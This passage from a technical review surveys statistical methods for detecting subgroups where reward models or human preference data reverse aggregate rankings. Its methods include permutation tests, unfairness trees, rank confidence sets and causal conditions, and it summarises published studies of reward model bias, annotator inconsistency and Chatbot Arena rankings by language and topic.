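Testing on separate data also reduces the correction for multiple tests. If an analyst carries only three leaves over to the test data, the correction covers three tests and the z threshold falls to 2.39. However, splitting the data makes the sample smaller. Half of the 50 short prompts would leave 25 for the test, and a 70% majority among 25 has a z of 2.0, so the split would not establish the reversal either. The test data can also be used only once. If an analyst changes the cut from 20 words to 25 after seeing the result, the test data have become part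 of the search.

### Shuffled data and the distribution of false discoveries

If there are too few prompts to divide, the analyst can measure how good a false discovery the search tends to produce. Duivesteijn (2013), in *Exceptional Model Mining*, does this with swap randomisation. Applied to rankings, it has four steps:

1. Keep the descriptors in place and shuffle the rankings among the prompts. The aggregate ranking stays the same, but any link between descriptors and rankings is now accidental.
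2. Run the whole search on the shuffled table, with the same quality measure and the same limits on size and depth, and record the best score.
3. Repeat this many times to obtain the distribution of false discoveries.
4. Compare the scores from the real data with this distribution.

The shuffled searches test as many conditions as the real search, with the same overlaps between them, so the comparison needs no further correction for the number of conditions.

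If 200 unrelated descriptors each picked out half of the 100 prompts, the detailed answer would typically win about 46% or 74% of the time in the most extreme half, compared with 60% overall. A search through such descriptors can therefore easily turn up a small reversal by chance. The observed figure for short prompts, 30%, is far outside this range. But shuffling tests only whether a subgroup differs from the aggregate. The detailed answer's expected win rate in a shuffled subgroup is 60%, not 50%, so a significant result does not establish a reversal.

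Shuffling has to move each prompt's ranking as a unit. Duivesteijn shuffles each outcome column separately. If the table had one column of scores per response type, this would combine scores from different prompts, which are not comparable.

Duivesteijn searched 20 standard datasets for the 1,000 best subgroups and kept only those significant at the 1% level. All of the subgroups survived in five datasets, 31% in one with 958 rows, and only 5% in the smallest, which had 24 rows. A more recent application, *Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics* (2026), shows why a subgroup's score should be compared with the scores of false discoveries rather than with zero. In 1,000 runs on randomised data from surgical patients, the false discoveries had an average score of 16.9 and a standard deviation of 2.77. If these scores are normally distributed, a subgroup would need a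 score of about 21.5 to be significant at the 5% level.

The normal curve is a weak point of the method. Duivesteijn justifies it by the central limit theorem, but this theorem is about averages, whereas the best score in a search is a maximum, and maxima often have a longer upper tail. A safer option is to count how many shuffled searches beat the real one. With 1,000 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, which is low enough to accept a subgroup but too coarse to rank the strongest ones. (There is also a more drastic kind of swap randomisation, which keeps every row and column total in a table of zeros and ones. *Summarizing Data Succinctly with the Most Informative Itemsets* (2019) notes that no theory establishes how many swaps it needs. Shuffling whole rankings avoids the problem, because a computer can draw a random order directly.)

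A tree can apply the same idea at every split. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, developed an "unfairness tree" for models that predict medical risks. In its main version, it looks for groups of patients in which the average difference between outcome and prediction,

$$\delta(z) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y - \hat s \mid Z = z\,],$$

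is far from zero. Here $Y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, $\hat s$ is the predicted risk and $Z$ stands for the descriptors. At each node, the algorithm shuffles the pairs of outcomes and predictions 500 times and splits only if the smallest p-value passes a Bonferroni correction. In simulations with 1,000 patients and no real differences, it made a split 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. When the risk model had large errors in some groups, it made a split 94% of the time.

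The same tree could test a reward model against human choices. $Y$ would be the annotator's choice, and $\hat s$ would be the probability $\sigma(d)$ that the reward model assigns to it. The leaves would then show where the model mispredicts those choices.

The 5% applies to the tests at a single node, not to the whole tree. Neher and Wolfson describe the estimates in the leaves as exploratory. They checked theirs on data from 30,510 heart attack patients, growing the trees on 60% of the patients and testing them on a separate 20%. The estimates from the two sets were highly correlated. Ignoring leaves with fewer than 50 patients gave a reasonable balance between stability and the number of subgroups kept.

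### Stability and fresh prompts

A subgroup finding can depend on random choices in the procedure as well as on chance in the data. Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson looked for groups in which a lung cancer risk model performed differently, using records of 48,909 people from a screening trial. Their method divides the data at random when it selects the final tree, so they ran it with 1,000 random seeds. The tree had no splits in 70% of the runs, so someone who ran the analysis once would have had a 30% chance of reporting a subgroup. The researchers concluded from the 1,000 runs that performance did not vary substantially.

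In their simulations, such trees also missed real subgroups, so the absence of a split is poor evidence that two groups are alike. Three versions of the method made false splits in 2% to 9% of datasets with no subgroups. When there were four subgroups, no version recovered exactly the right tree in more than 8% of datasets, partly because pruning removed real splits.

Repeating the search on random resamples of the prompts is a useful check, and a subgroup that keeps disappearing is doubtful. A subgroup that keeps recurring still needs to be tested on new data, because the resamples are drawn from the same prompts, and a chance pattern in those prompts will recur in many of the resamples.

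New data are easy to get for a reward model. The analyst writes down the condition, the response types and which type is expected to score higher, then collects new prompts that meet the condition and runs one test. If the true share of short prompts on which the concise answer wins is 70%, about 60 new prompts give a 90% chance of showing a majority at the 5% level. The original estimate is probably inflated, so it is safer to plan for a smaller majority. If the true share is 60%, the test needs about 260 prompts for the same chance.

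The new prompts should preferably come from another source, and a different language model should write the responses. A held-out half of the original data has the same templates and labelling errors, and its responses come from the same model. If that model writes poor detailed answers to short prompts, the held-out half will reproduce the false finding that the reward model prefers less detail on those prompts.

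### Confidence sets for ranks

The tests so far compare one pair of response types. For a full ranking, the analyst needs to know which parts of the order the data support. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) address this for language models. They fit a Bradley–Terry covariate model, with features of the prompt as the descriptors, and calculate confidence intervals for the differences in strength on a given kind of prompt. The intervals are wide enough to hold for all the relevant pairs at once. The data resolve the order of two models if the interval for their difference excludes zero. If $a$ of the $M$ models are clearly stronger than a given model and $b$ clearly weaker, its possible ranks run from $a+1$ to $M-b$.

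The same rule applies to response types. If the detailed and concise answers both clearly beat a refusal but the order between them is unresolved, each could rank first or second, and the refusal ranks third.

Avelar Menendez and colleagues applied the method to about 55,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, with prompt length as the only feature. These are some of the 95% sets of possible ranks for four of the five language models:

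| Prompt length in tokens | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-0613 | Claude 2.1 | Vicuna-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 87 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 5 |
| 131 to 239 | 1 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 2–5 |
| 470 to 973 | 1–3 | 1–5 | 2–5 | 1–5 |
| 1,127 or more | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 |

For prompts longer than 1,127 tokens, the data are not sufficient to rank any model above another. A leaderboard without uncertainty estimates would still show reversals on long prompts, because the estimated ranks change as prompts get longer.

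Some divergences do hold up. In a second dataset, with about 140,000 votes tagged by prompt type, Grok-4 ranked first of ten models on creative prompts and last on complex coding prompts, and each 95% set contained only that rank. Qwen-Max ranked second on the coding prompts (95% set 1 to 3) and ninth on the creative ones (4 to 10). Most other differences were much less certain. For example, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest estimated strength for creative writing, but its rank could have been anything from 1 to 7.

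In this second analysis, the 95% confidence level applies to the rank of one model on one kind of prompt. The tables for prompts with a single tag contain 100 confidence sets, and about five of them could miss the true rank, so picking out the most striking ones brings back the problem of multiple comparisons. The sets are also based on the assumption that the effects of tags are additive. If "creative" and "specific" interact, the estimated ranking for prompts with both tags could be wrong even if its sets are narrow.

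### Differences in length, quality and mix

A divergence can pass all of these tests and still not be a difference in preference. The example below uses an invented reward model that always prefers the answer closer to 200 words:

| Topic | Concise answer | Detailed answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60 words | 250 words | detailed |
| Code | 150 words | 500 words | concise |

The ranking of the response types reverses between chat and code even though the same rule applies to both, and the reversal would appear again on new prompts. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a case where the rule itself changes, because the best length for a summary is shorter than for creative writing. An analyst can distinguish the two cases by comparing answers of the same lengths on both topics.

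Quality can vary between topics in the same way. If the language model that wrote the responses makes more mistakes in long answers about law than in long answers about cooking, a preference for short legal answers may only be a preference for correct ones.

The mix of prompts can also mislead, as in Simpson's paradox, where a pattern in the whole dataset reverses inside every subgroup. *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) gives the example of a US job-training programme whose participants earned less than non-participants overall, but more when Black and non-Black people were compared separately. Black people had lower incomes because of social disadvantage and were more likely to join, which pulled down the participants' average.

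Direct comparisons of two response types on the same prompts are immune to this paradox. The overall share of wins is a weighted average of the shares in the subgroups, so it always lies between them. The danger arises when an analyst compares groups of annotators who judged different prompts. In this invented case, younger annotators judged mostly coding prompts and older ones mostly requests for advice:

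| Prompts | Younger: comparisons | Younger: chose concise | Older: comparisons | Older: chose concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80 | 40% | 20 | 30% |
| Advice | 20 | 80% | 80 | 70% |
| All | 100 | 48% | 100 | 62% |

On each of the two topics, older and younger annotators have the same majority preference, and the older annotators chose the concise answer less often. But the totals across both topics suggest that most older annotators want concise answers and most younger ones do not. A search would report a reversal if it used only age, but not if it split on topic first.

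Teng and Lin distinguish this kind of imbalance from effects that truly differ between subgroups. Even when the effects truly differ, the aggregate depends on the mix of subgroups. Among the 1,000 prompts discussed earlier, annotators chose the detailed answer on 70% of ordinary prompts and 20% of hurried ones. If those rates stayed the same but hurried prompts rose from 10% to more than 40% of the data, the overall majority would switch to the concise answer, and the ordinary prompts would become the divergent subgroup.

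Adding descriptors does not always help. Teng and Lin exclude variables that both the cause and the outcome influence, because splitting on them can create associations that do not exist in the whole population. In preference data, one such variable would be whether the user continued the conversation, which may depend on both the length of the answer and how much the user liked it.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

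Human labels add another source of error because annotators don't always repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to their stored personal memories and one without. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance.

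Labels with 68% repeat agreement can substantially understate a real preference. Suppose everyone has a settled preference and each answer matches it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two answers from the same person then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 0.68 when $p = 0.8$. If 70% of people truly prefer the concise answer, the expected share of concise choices is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. With 50 labels, the z-score against an even split would fall from 2.8 to 1.7. This random inconsistency cannot turn a real majority into a minority on average, but it makes real reversals harder to confirm.

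*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured inconsistency in two existing datasets with ratings on a 100-point scale. It counted a pair of very similar items as inconsistent if the same person's ratings of them differed by at least 15 points.

| Dataset | What people rated | Inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Responses from language models | 136 of 683 (19.9%) |
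| PluriHarms | How harmful a prompt is | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and it overstates the problem because in four of them one prompt really was more harmful than the other. For the three pairs with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

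Some people in PRISM rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person's ratings differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 of these involved content that gave no real basis for a preference, such as a greeting that one person rated 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, and that another 14 involved responses that could reasonably be judged in several ways. A subgroup search among such prompts may find little except noise, so repeating a few items per topic would help an analyst decide which topics are worth searching.

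In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Two groups could therefore appear to differ because one contains more inconsistent annotators. This seems unlikely for demographic groups, since demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency. It is also unclear whether inconsistent annotators should be removed. Their more lenient ratings may partly reflect a real opinion, and Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing them produces a better reward model.

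Labels may also go wrong together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' judgements in the same direction. They offer this as a hypothesis and have no data on it yet, but the statistical point holds for any shared influence, including one annotator supplying many labels. If labels come in batches of $m$ with a correlation of $\rho$ inside each batch, $n$ labels carry about as much information as

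$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Fifty labels in batches of ten with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about 26. Shuffling or resampling individual labels hides this loss, so the analyst should shuffle or resample whole batches or annotators instead.

### What causal claims require

The claim that a medical question makes people want a more concise answer is causal, so it requires much more support than the observation that annotators in a dataset chose concise answers more often on medical questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give three conditions that are together sufficient for such a causal claim. First, the recorded label must be the choice the person would make when shown that prompt and those responses. Second, which texts a person judges must be unrelated to what they would prefer (unconfoundedness). Third, every relevant combination must have some chance of occurring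 (positivity, or overlap when the condition applies within each kind of user).

The second condition often fails when people judge answers to their own prompts, as they do in Chatbot Arena. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other people and also prefer more technical answers. The data would then show a preference for technical answers to specialised questions even if the kind of question had no effect on anyone's preference. Assigning prompts and responses to annotators at random would remove the link between expertise and the kind of question. If that is impossible, the analyst has to record expertise and compare experts only with other experts.

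That comparison is impossible without overlap. If no layperson judged a specialised question, the data contain nothing about what laypeople would choose. Overlap requires the features that matter to occur in all combinations, such as specialised questions with plain answers and everyday questions with technical ones. It doesn't require every person to see the same texts, which would be infeasible with natural language.

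Kobalczyk and van der Schaar demonstrated the problem with a version of HH-RLHF that labeled every pair for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained reward models that received the objective as an input, and varied how often the objective matched the type of prompt. When it always matched in training, all three model designs had just under 55% accuracy on mismatched cases, such as judging the helpfulness of replies to provocative prompts. Accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatches. A reward model's ranking on a rare combination of prompt and objective may therefore be little more accurate than chance, even if it consistently reverses the aggregate on fresh prompts.

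Correlated qualities in the responses cause a milder version of the same failure. In another experiment, the labels depended on truthfulness and on how well a response followed instructions. The reward model was tested on data where these qualities were negatively correlated. Its accuracy was 64.5% when they were uncorrelated in training, but 57.8% when their training correlation was 0.9. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63.

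Causal claims about the reward model alone are easier to test, because an analyst can change its input. Adding "I have two minutes" to a random half of the prompts, while keeping the responses fixed, shows whether the phrase changes their ranking. Users did not choose which prompts would contain the phrase, so differences between users cannot explain the result. The experiment would not show whether people in a hurry want what the reward model predicts.

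## Subgroups found in reward models and preference data

No published study appears to have run a tree or a subgroup search on a reward model's rankings and then confirmed the results on fresh prompts. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who chose their groups beforehand, such as age bands, languages or kinds of stereotype. Some studied reward models, some studied people's votes, and some studied other language models that label text in place of people. A finding about one of these may not hold for the others.

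### Whose opinions reward models match

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared seven open-source reward models with the opinions of demographic groups chosen beforehand, using two datasets. OpinionQA has 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans, with answers from 60 groups based on 12 traits such as age, income and religion. PRISM has 27,172 conversations in which people gave feedback on language models, and also has 60 groups, based on nine participant traits such as education and region.

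The reward model scores every possible answer to a question, and a softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. For questions whose $N$ answers have a natural order, the alignment between the model's shares $D_M$ and a group's shares $D_G$ is

$$1 - \frac{W(D_M, D_G)}{N-1},$$

averaged over all questions. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale that answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a model scores "agree", "unsure" and "disagree" at 2, 1 and 0, which gives shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. If a group's shares are 30%, 30% and 40%, the distance is 0.68 steps out of a possible 2, so the alignment is 0.66. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the same order of answers but lowers the alignment to 0.52.

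The result therefore depends on how widely a model spreads its scores, which may help explain why the choice of model mattered more than the choice of group. On PRISM, where Yang used a distance measure for unordered answers, alignment with all participants together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models.

The order of the groups was more stable. Yang ranked the OpinionQA groups by their alignment with each model and found a mean Spearman correlation of 0.67 between models (1 means identical rankings). The correlation was 0.91 among income groups and 0.83 among political parties, but only 0.30 among ethnic groups and 0.05 for citizenship. Alignment was highest for people from the American South and people with less formal education, and lowest for some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

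A stable order does not mean that the gaps between groups are large. A model that gave every answer the same score would still match some groups better than others, because its equal distribution across answers would be closest to the groups whose members are most divided. Several models with fairly flat scores on opinion questions would therefore order groups similarly without having learned anyone's opinions, which may explain the stability. Alignment also does not show whether a model and a group prefer opposite answers, so these results are not evidence of reversals.

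Yang then tested whether a prompt could make a model match a particular group more closely. The prompts described a person from the group, told the model to answer as a member of it, or included a survey question about the trait with the person's answer. The changes were statistically significant but small, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15, and most models matched the target group better without these prompts. Yang collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may respond more strongly.

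### Opposite preferences that cancel out

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) found preferences that nearly vanish in the aggregate because they point in opposite directions. They tested 27 models, including 16 dedicated reward models, and analysed five highly ranked reward models in depth. The categories came with the datasets, so these subgroups were also fixed in advance.

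One of the datasets, StereoSet, pairs a continuation of a short text that fits a stereotype with one that contradicts it. If a model scores the second one higher in a share $p$ of pairs, the log-odds are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so zero means no overall preference. The reward model Skywork-8B had these results, with the shares calculated from the published log-odds:

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Log-odds | Contradicting continuation scores higher |
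|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | −0.560 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | −0.315 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | +0.289 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | +0.416 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | −0.037 | 49% |

The overall figure looks neutral only because of the dataset's mix of gender and race pairs. If 976 pairs were about gender and 242 about race, the same preferences would produce an overall figure of 42%.

All five models showed this pattern, leaning towards gender stereotypes and away from religious ones, although with only 78 pairs the religious result was statistically clear for just one model. Among the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the opposite. The counts for occupational stereotypes were the same. On race, seven models significantly preferred the stereotype and seven its opposite. Yang found no common pattern on StereoSet among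 the seven older models, but that test also offered an unrelated sentence, which some models chose about as often as the relevant ones.

Different tests of the same bias can give different results. On Winogender, which changes only the pronoun in a sentence, ArmoRM-8B had almost no preference between male and female versions (log-odds of 0.03), but on StereoSet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models (−0.69). These results are compatible. If a model preferred "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers, those preferences could again cancel out over all occupations.

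Prompt wording also affects the models' choices. An explicit instruction to complete the sentence changed between 9% and 32% of them on Winogender. On StereoSet, where the gender, profession and race results had a clear direction, a similar instruction did not change it, so the StereoSet pattern is more robust to prompt wording.

A prompt can make a reward model's preference falsely appear reversed. In a test of ethical judgement, INF-ORM-70B scored the right option higher on 98% of items about character traits, but on only 42% of items where the right option was the more pleasant of two situations. The prompt was a fixed question that did not ask for a pleasant situation. With a prompt that did, the model was right 69% of the time.

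### Features that predict people's choices

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, studied people's preferences and let the data supply the features. They analysed seven datasets, including HH-RLHF, PRISM, votes from Chatbot Arena, comparisons based on Reddit upvotes, and Community Alignment, a dataset built from responses written to express diverse values. The method has three steps:

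1. A language model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers (an embedding). A sparse autoencoder then learns to describe the difference between the two responses in a pair with 32 features, of which only about four are active for any one pair.
2. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the responses. A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if these labels correlate significantly with the feature.
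3. For each feature $z_j$, a logistic regression predicts the choice from the feature and the difference in length $\ell$:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell).$$

The researchers convert each $\beta_j$ into a change in win rate between responses of equal length. Predictions from the 32 features achieved on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. The figure was 93% on Chatbot Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, where the features evidently miss much of what drives choices. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing. At least one active feature matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

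The features also show which preferences a dataset can measure. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instructions to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment's responses came from one model prompted for diversity and differ more in content, such as whether they give practical steps or advice about mindset.

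Several of the strongest preferences concern refusing or avoiding a request:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate role-play | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 | 23% |
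| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |

Arena users tended to vote against refusals, and Movva and colleagues confirmed that the refusal feature was strongest where one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied. In HH-RLHF, the labels favour the refusal in such cases, although they disfavour deflection in general. HH-RLHF therefore also seems to contain a reversal, since a direct answer usually wins except when the request is violent or illegal.

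To compare the datasets directly, the researchers had a language model label the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena and lowered it on HH-RLHF. Arena voters liked an informal tone, while PRISM participants disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison.

These are differences between datasets, which vary in their prompts, responses and instructions as well as their annotators. In part of HH-RLHF, annotators compared replies by harmfulness rather than helpfulness. Arena voters judge answers to their own requests, so those who ask for toxic content presumably want it. The conflict over refusals could therefore arise even if the same people had produced both datasets.

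The conflict affects reward models, whatever its cause. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the Arena votes and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2. It scored 8.9%, compared with 25% for guessing, which means it had learned the Arena preference well enough to choose unsafe answers more often than chance. Reversing the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest raised the score to 46.2% without a measurable loss elsewhere.

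The method has two limitations for finding subgroups. First, Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions. The version published in 2026 explains that correctness may dominate those choices and that embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Second, the features describe only the responses. Adding the prompt did not improve predictions on average, but without it the analysis cannot show that a preference depends on the kind of prompt. On Community Alignment, for example, mentioning sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points, even though three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. The effect might be much weaker, or reversed, on prompts about the environment.

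### Differences between annotators

Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could also estimate a separate effect of each feature for every annotator who had judged enough pairs. They assumed that these effects follow a normal distribution with mean $\beta_j$ and standard deviation $\tau_j$. A large $\tau_j$ means that annotators differ, and the two numbers together determine how many of them prefer the opposite of what the average annotator prefers:

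| Feature | $\beta_j$ | $\tau_j$ | Annotators with the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Drafts in prose, without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Concrete suggestions instead of ethical or philosophical critique | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |

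The researchers estimated the 18%, and the other percentages follow from the same normal curve. Random inconsistency could not easily produce these minorities, because an annotator who chooses at random has an effect near zero, not a reversed one. A reward model that learns only the average would get the preferred format wrong for nearly one annotator in five.

The researchers also tested whether the effects vary with country, age, gender, education and politics. After correcting for the number of features, they found 17 significant combinations of feature and trait, including five for country, five for politics and one for age. The preference about lists varied with age, gender and education, and the preference about spiritual reflections varied most clearly with politics.

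The published p-values do not show how large these differences are or whether any group's majority preference reverses. The p-values are also probably too small, because the regressions treat every choice as independent even though some annotators made hundreds of choices.

Annotators differed most in their preference for prose formatting. Movva and colleagues learned each annotator's weight for this feature from 16 of that person's conversations, but this improved predictions of the person's other choices by only 1.1% (measured by AUROC).

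### Rankings by language and topic

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* compared how 52 language models rank on different kinds of prompt, using about 89,000 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena. The researchers chose groups beforehand by language, language family, task and combinations of these, then fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to each of 388 groups with at least 50 votes. The top five models in the global ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average between language families, and one of them, Grok-4, ranked last for Afro-Asiatic languages. Grouping by language made the rankings much more decisive, while grouping by task alone changed little.

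The researchers then asked how many rankings it takes to cover most votes, where a ranking covers a vote if it gives the actual winner at least a chosen probability. The global ranking covered 21% of votes, while a set of five rankings covered more than 96% at the same threshold. They conclude that the vast majority of users fall into one of five preference clusters.

This conclusion does not follow, because a vote counts as covered if any ranking in the set fits it, whatever language the voter used. A single ranking and its exact reverse would cover every vote if the gaps between scores were large enough. Five unrelated rankings with large gaps would cover about 97% of votes by chance, since each has an even chance of placing the winner above the loser and $1 - (1/2)^5 = 0.97$. Small groups can easily produce large gaps, because 50 votes are too few to estimate the scores of 52 models precisely.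 The rankings in the set chosen for a threshold of 65% came from Thai prompts, Dutch creative prompts, Japanese maths, Arabic code and Romanian domain-knowledge questions. None came from English prompts, yet the set covered at least 95% of all votes.

The changes in rank between languages are better evidence, but they are also partly based on small groups, and some models may simply write certain languages badly.

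Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, derived topics from the text of the prompts rather than from differences in ranking. They grouped short descriptions of the prompts into 400 clusters, had a language model organise these into broader categories, and corrected the result by hand. This gave 53 mid-level topics for 135,634 votes on 53 language models.

The Spearman correlation between a topic's ranking of models by win rate and the overall ranking exceeded 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. It was lowest for data processing (0.60), web front ends (0.70) and simple factual questions (0.76). Even for data processing, the order of models was more similar to the overall order than different from it.

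Chance accounts for some of the differences. An average topic has only about 70 decisive votes per model, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Comparing each topic with random sets of votes of the same size would show how low the correlation can fall by chance alone.

Some differences between topics are far too large to be noise. The model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in maths, with 138 wins and 30 losses. Its win rate in maths was more than eight standard errors from its win rate on other topics, and about 4.3 would be significant after correcting for testing every combination of model and topic. None of Anthropic's Claude models ranked in the overall top 20, but three ranked in the top five for data processing.

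These shifts reflect both the language models' ability and the voters' taste. In maths questions where two language models acting as judges agreed that exactly one response was correct, voters chose that response 74% of the time. When both responses were correct, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, and Jung and colleagues attribute these choices to the style of explanation. A reward model should rank correct answers first on every topic, so its ranking of response types should not change just because a different language model gives the correct answers.

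### Evidence that groups differ little

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) tested language models as substitutes for human annotators, using demographic groups chosen beforehand. In the main experiments, people's ratings of how polite or offensive a text is varied with age, gender and education. GPT-5.2's estimates of how many people would find a text offensive were least accurate for people aged 50 and over, missing by 25 to 28 percentage points, depending on the prompt, compared with 8 to 14 points for people aged 18 to 34.

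In an additional analysis, however, the researchers found no significant differences between demographic groups in the error rate of another model, gpt-oss-120b. They drew 1,000 human labels from each of three other datasets, covering irony, sarcasm and hate speech about Brexit, and had the model label the same texts with three kinds of prompt. None of the 21 tests was significant on any of the three datasets after a Bonferroni correction.

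The sarcasm dataset came closest to an exception. With examples in the prompt, the model disagreed with 38% of the labels from Black evaluators and with 23% to 30% of those from other ethnic groups. Mehrotra and colleagues considered this gap large enough to try their sampling method on, although the test does not establish it. Black evaluators supplied only about 114 of the labels, judging from the share they received under random sampling. By a rough calculation, a test with so few labels and such a strict threshold would reliably detect only gaps of about 17 points or more. The negative result therefore rules out very large differences but not moderate ones, and it applies to labels of single texts, not preferences between responses.

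Two other studies of language models as annotators, also with groups chosen beforehand, have mixed results. *AltRA-Test* (2026) uses DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety. Four language models passed a test of whether they could replace human annotators drawn from the whole pool, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. Most of the failures were narrow, and a model has more chances to fail in 13 tests than in one. Agreement between people was 0.14 to 0.25 within the groups, about the same as the 0.20 in the whole pool, so knowing someone's group would remove little of the disagreement.

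In content moderation, *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) reports that models agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. This held when the researchers built each model's profile from other datasets, but the best-matched groups varied by model when they used the same dataset as the annotators.

Other contrary evidence suggests that people choose for much the same reasons. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) studied 18,319 decisive Arena votes on single-turn English prompts. For each vote, they gave GPT-4o both responses and the winner, and it suggested why the voter preferred that response. They merged the resulting 4,469 reasons into 230 categories and kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the data. These 21 covered more than 89% of the original reasons.

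The paper's claim that the categories cover over 90% of real human preferences comes from a separate test. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of responses and picked reasons why somebody else might have chosen the winner. They selected "other reasons" 8.35% of the time. Neither figure measures reasons that the voters themselves gave. The categories are also very broad. "Clarity" alone combines 474 of the original reasons and applies to 48% of votes.

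Even with these broad categories, the reasons for votes varied by topic. Humour and engagement hardly appeared in votes on computer science but were common in votes on the arts and humanities, where accuracy, thoroughness and conciseness mattered less than average.

### How both sets of results could be true

People can judge responses by the same list of reasons and still rank them in opposite orders. Thoroughness appears in 39% of the votes that Vodrahalli and colleagues studied, and conciseness in 15%. A voter who values thoroughness and one who values conciseness both fit the same 21 categories, but they may disagree about every long answer. The finding limits how many features an analyst needs as descriptors, but it is little evidence of whether preferences on those features reverse between subgroups.

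Two groups can also disagree with each other when a model's error rate is the same for both. Suppose a language model labels ten texts as offensive or not. Younger annotators disagree with it about the first two, and older annotators disagree with it about the next two. The model's error rate is 20% for both groups, but the groups disagree with each other about four of the ten texts. An analyst has to compare the groups' labels item by item to find such differences.

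A demographic difference can be real but too small to reverse the majority preference in any group. If 12% of one age group and 24% of another preferred prose to lists, most people in both groups would still want lists. Movva and colleagues' results may well reflect small differences like this, with people differing considerably from one another and demographic traits accounting for only part of the variation. That would also explain why agreement in DICES-350 was hardly higher within groups than in the whole pool.

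The largest reversals found so far are between kinds of request or between whole datasets, not between demographic groups. This may mean that preferences depend more on the situation than on the person, but the datasets differ in too many ways for a fair comparison yet. The conflict over refusals would be a good test case. Researchers could show the same pairs of responses to Arena voters and hired annotators, and ask a random half of each group to choose the more helpful response and the other half to choose the less harmful one.

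| Result | Likely source of the conflict |
|---|---|
| Both groups prefer refusals only when told to avoid harm | Instructions |
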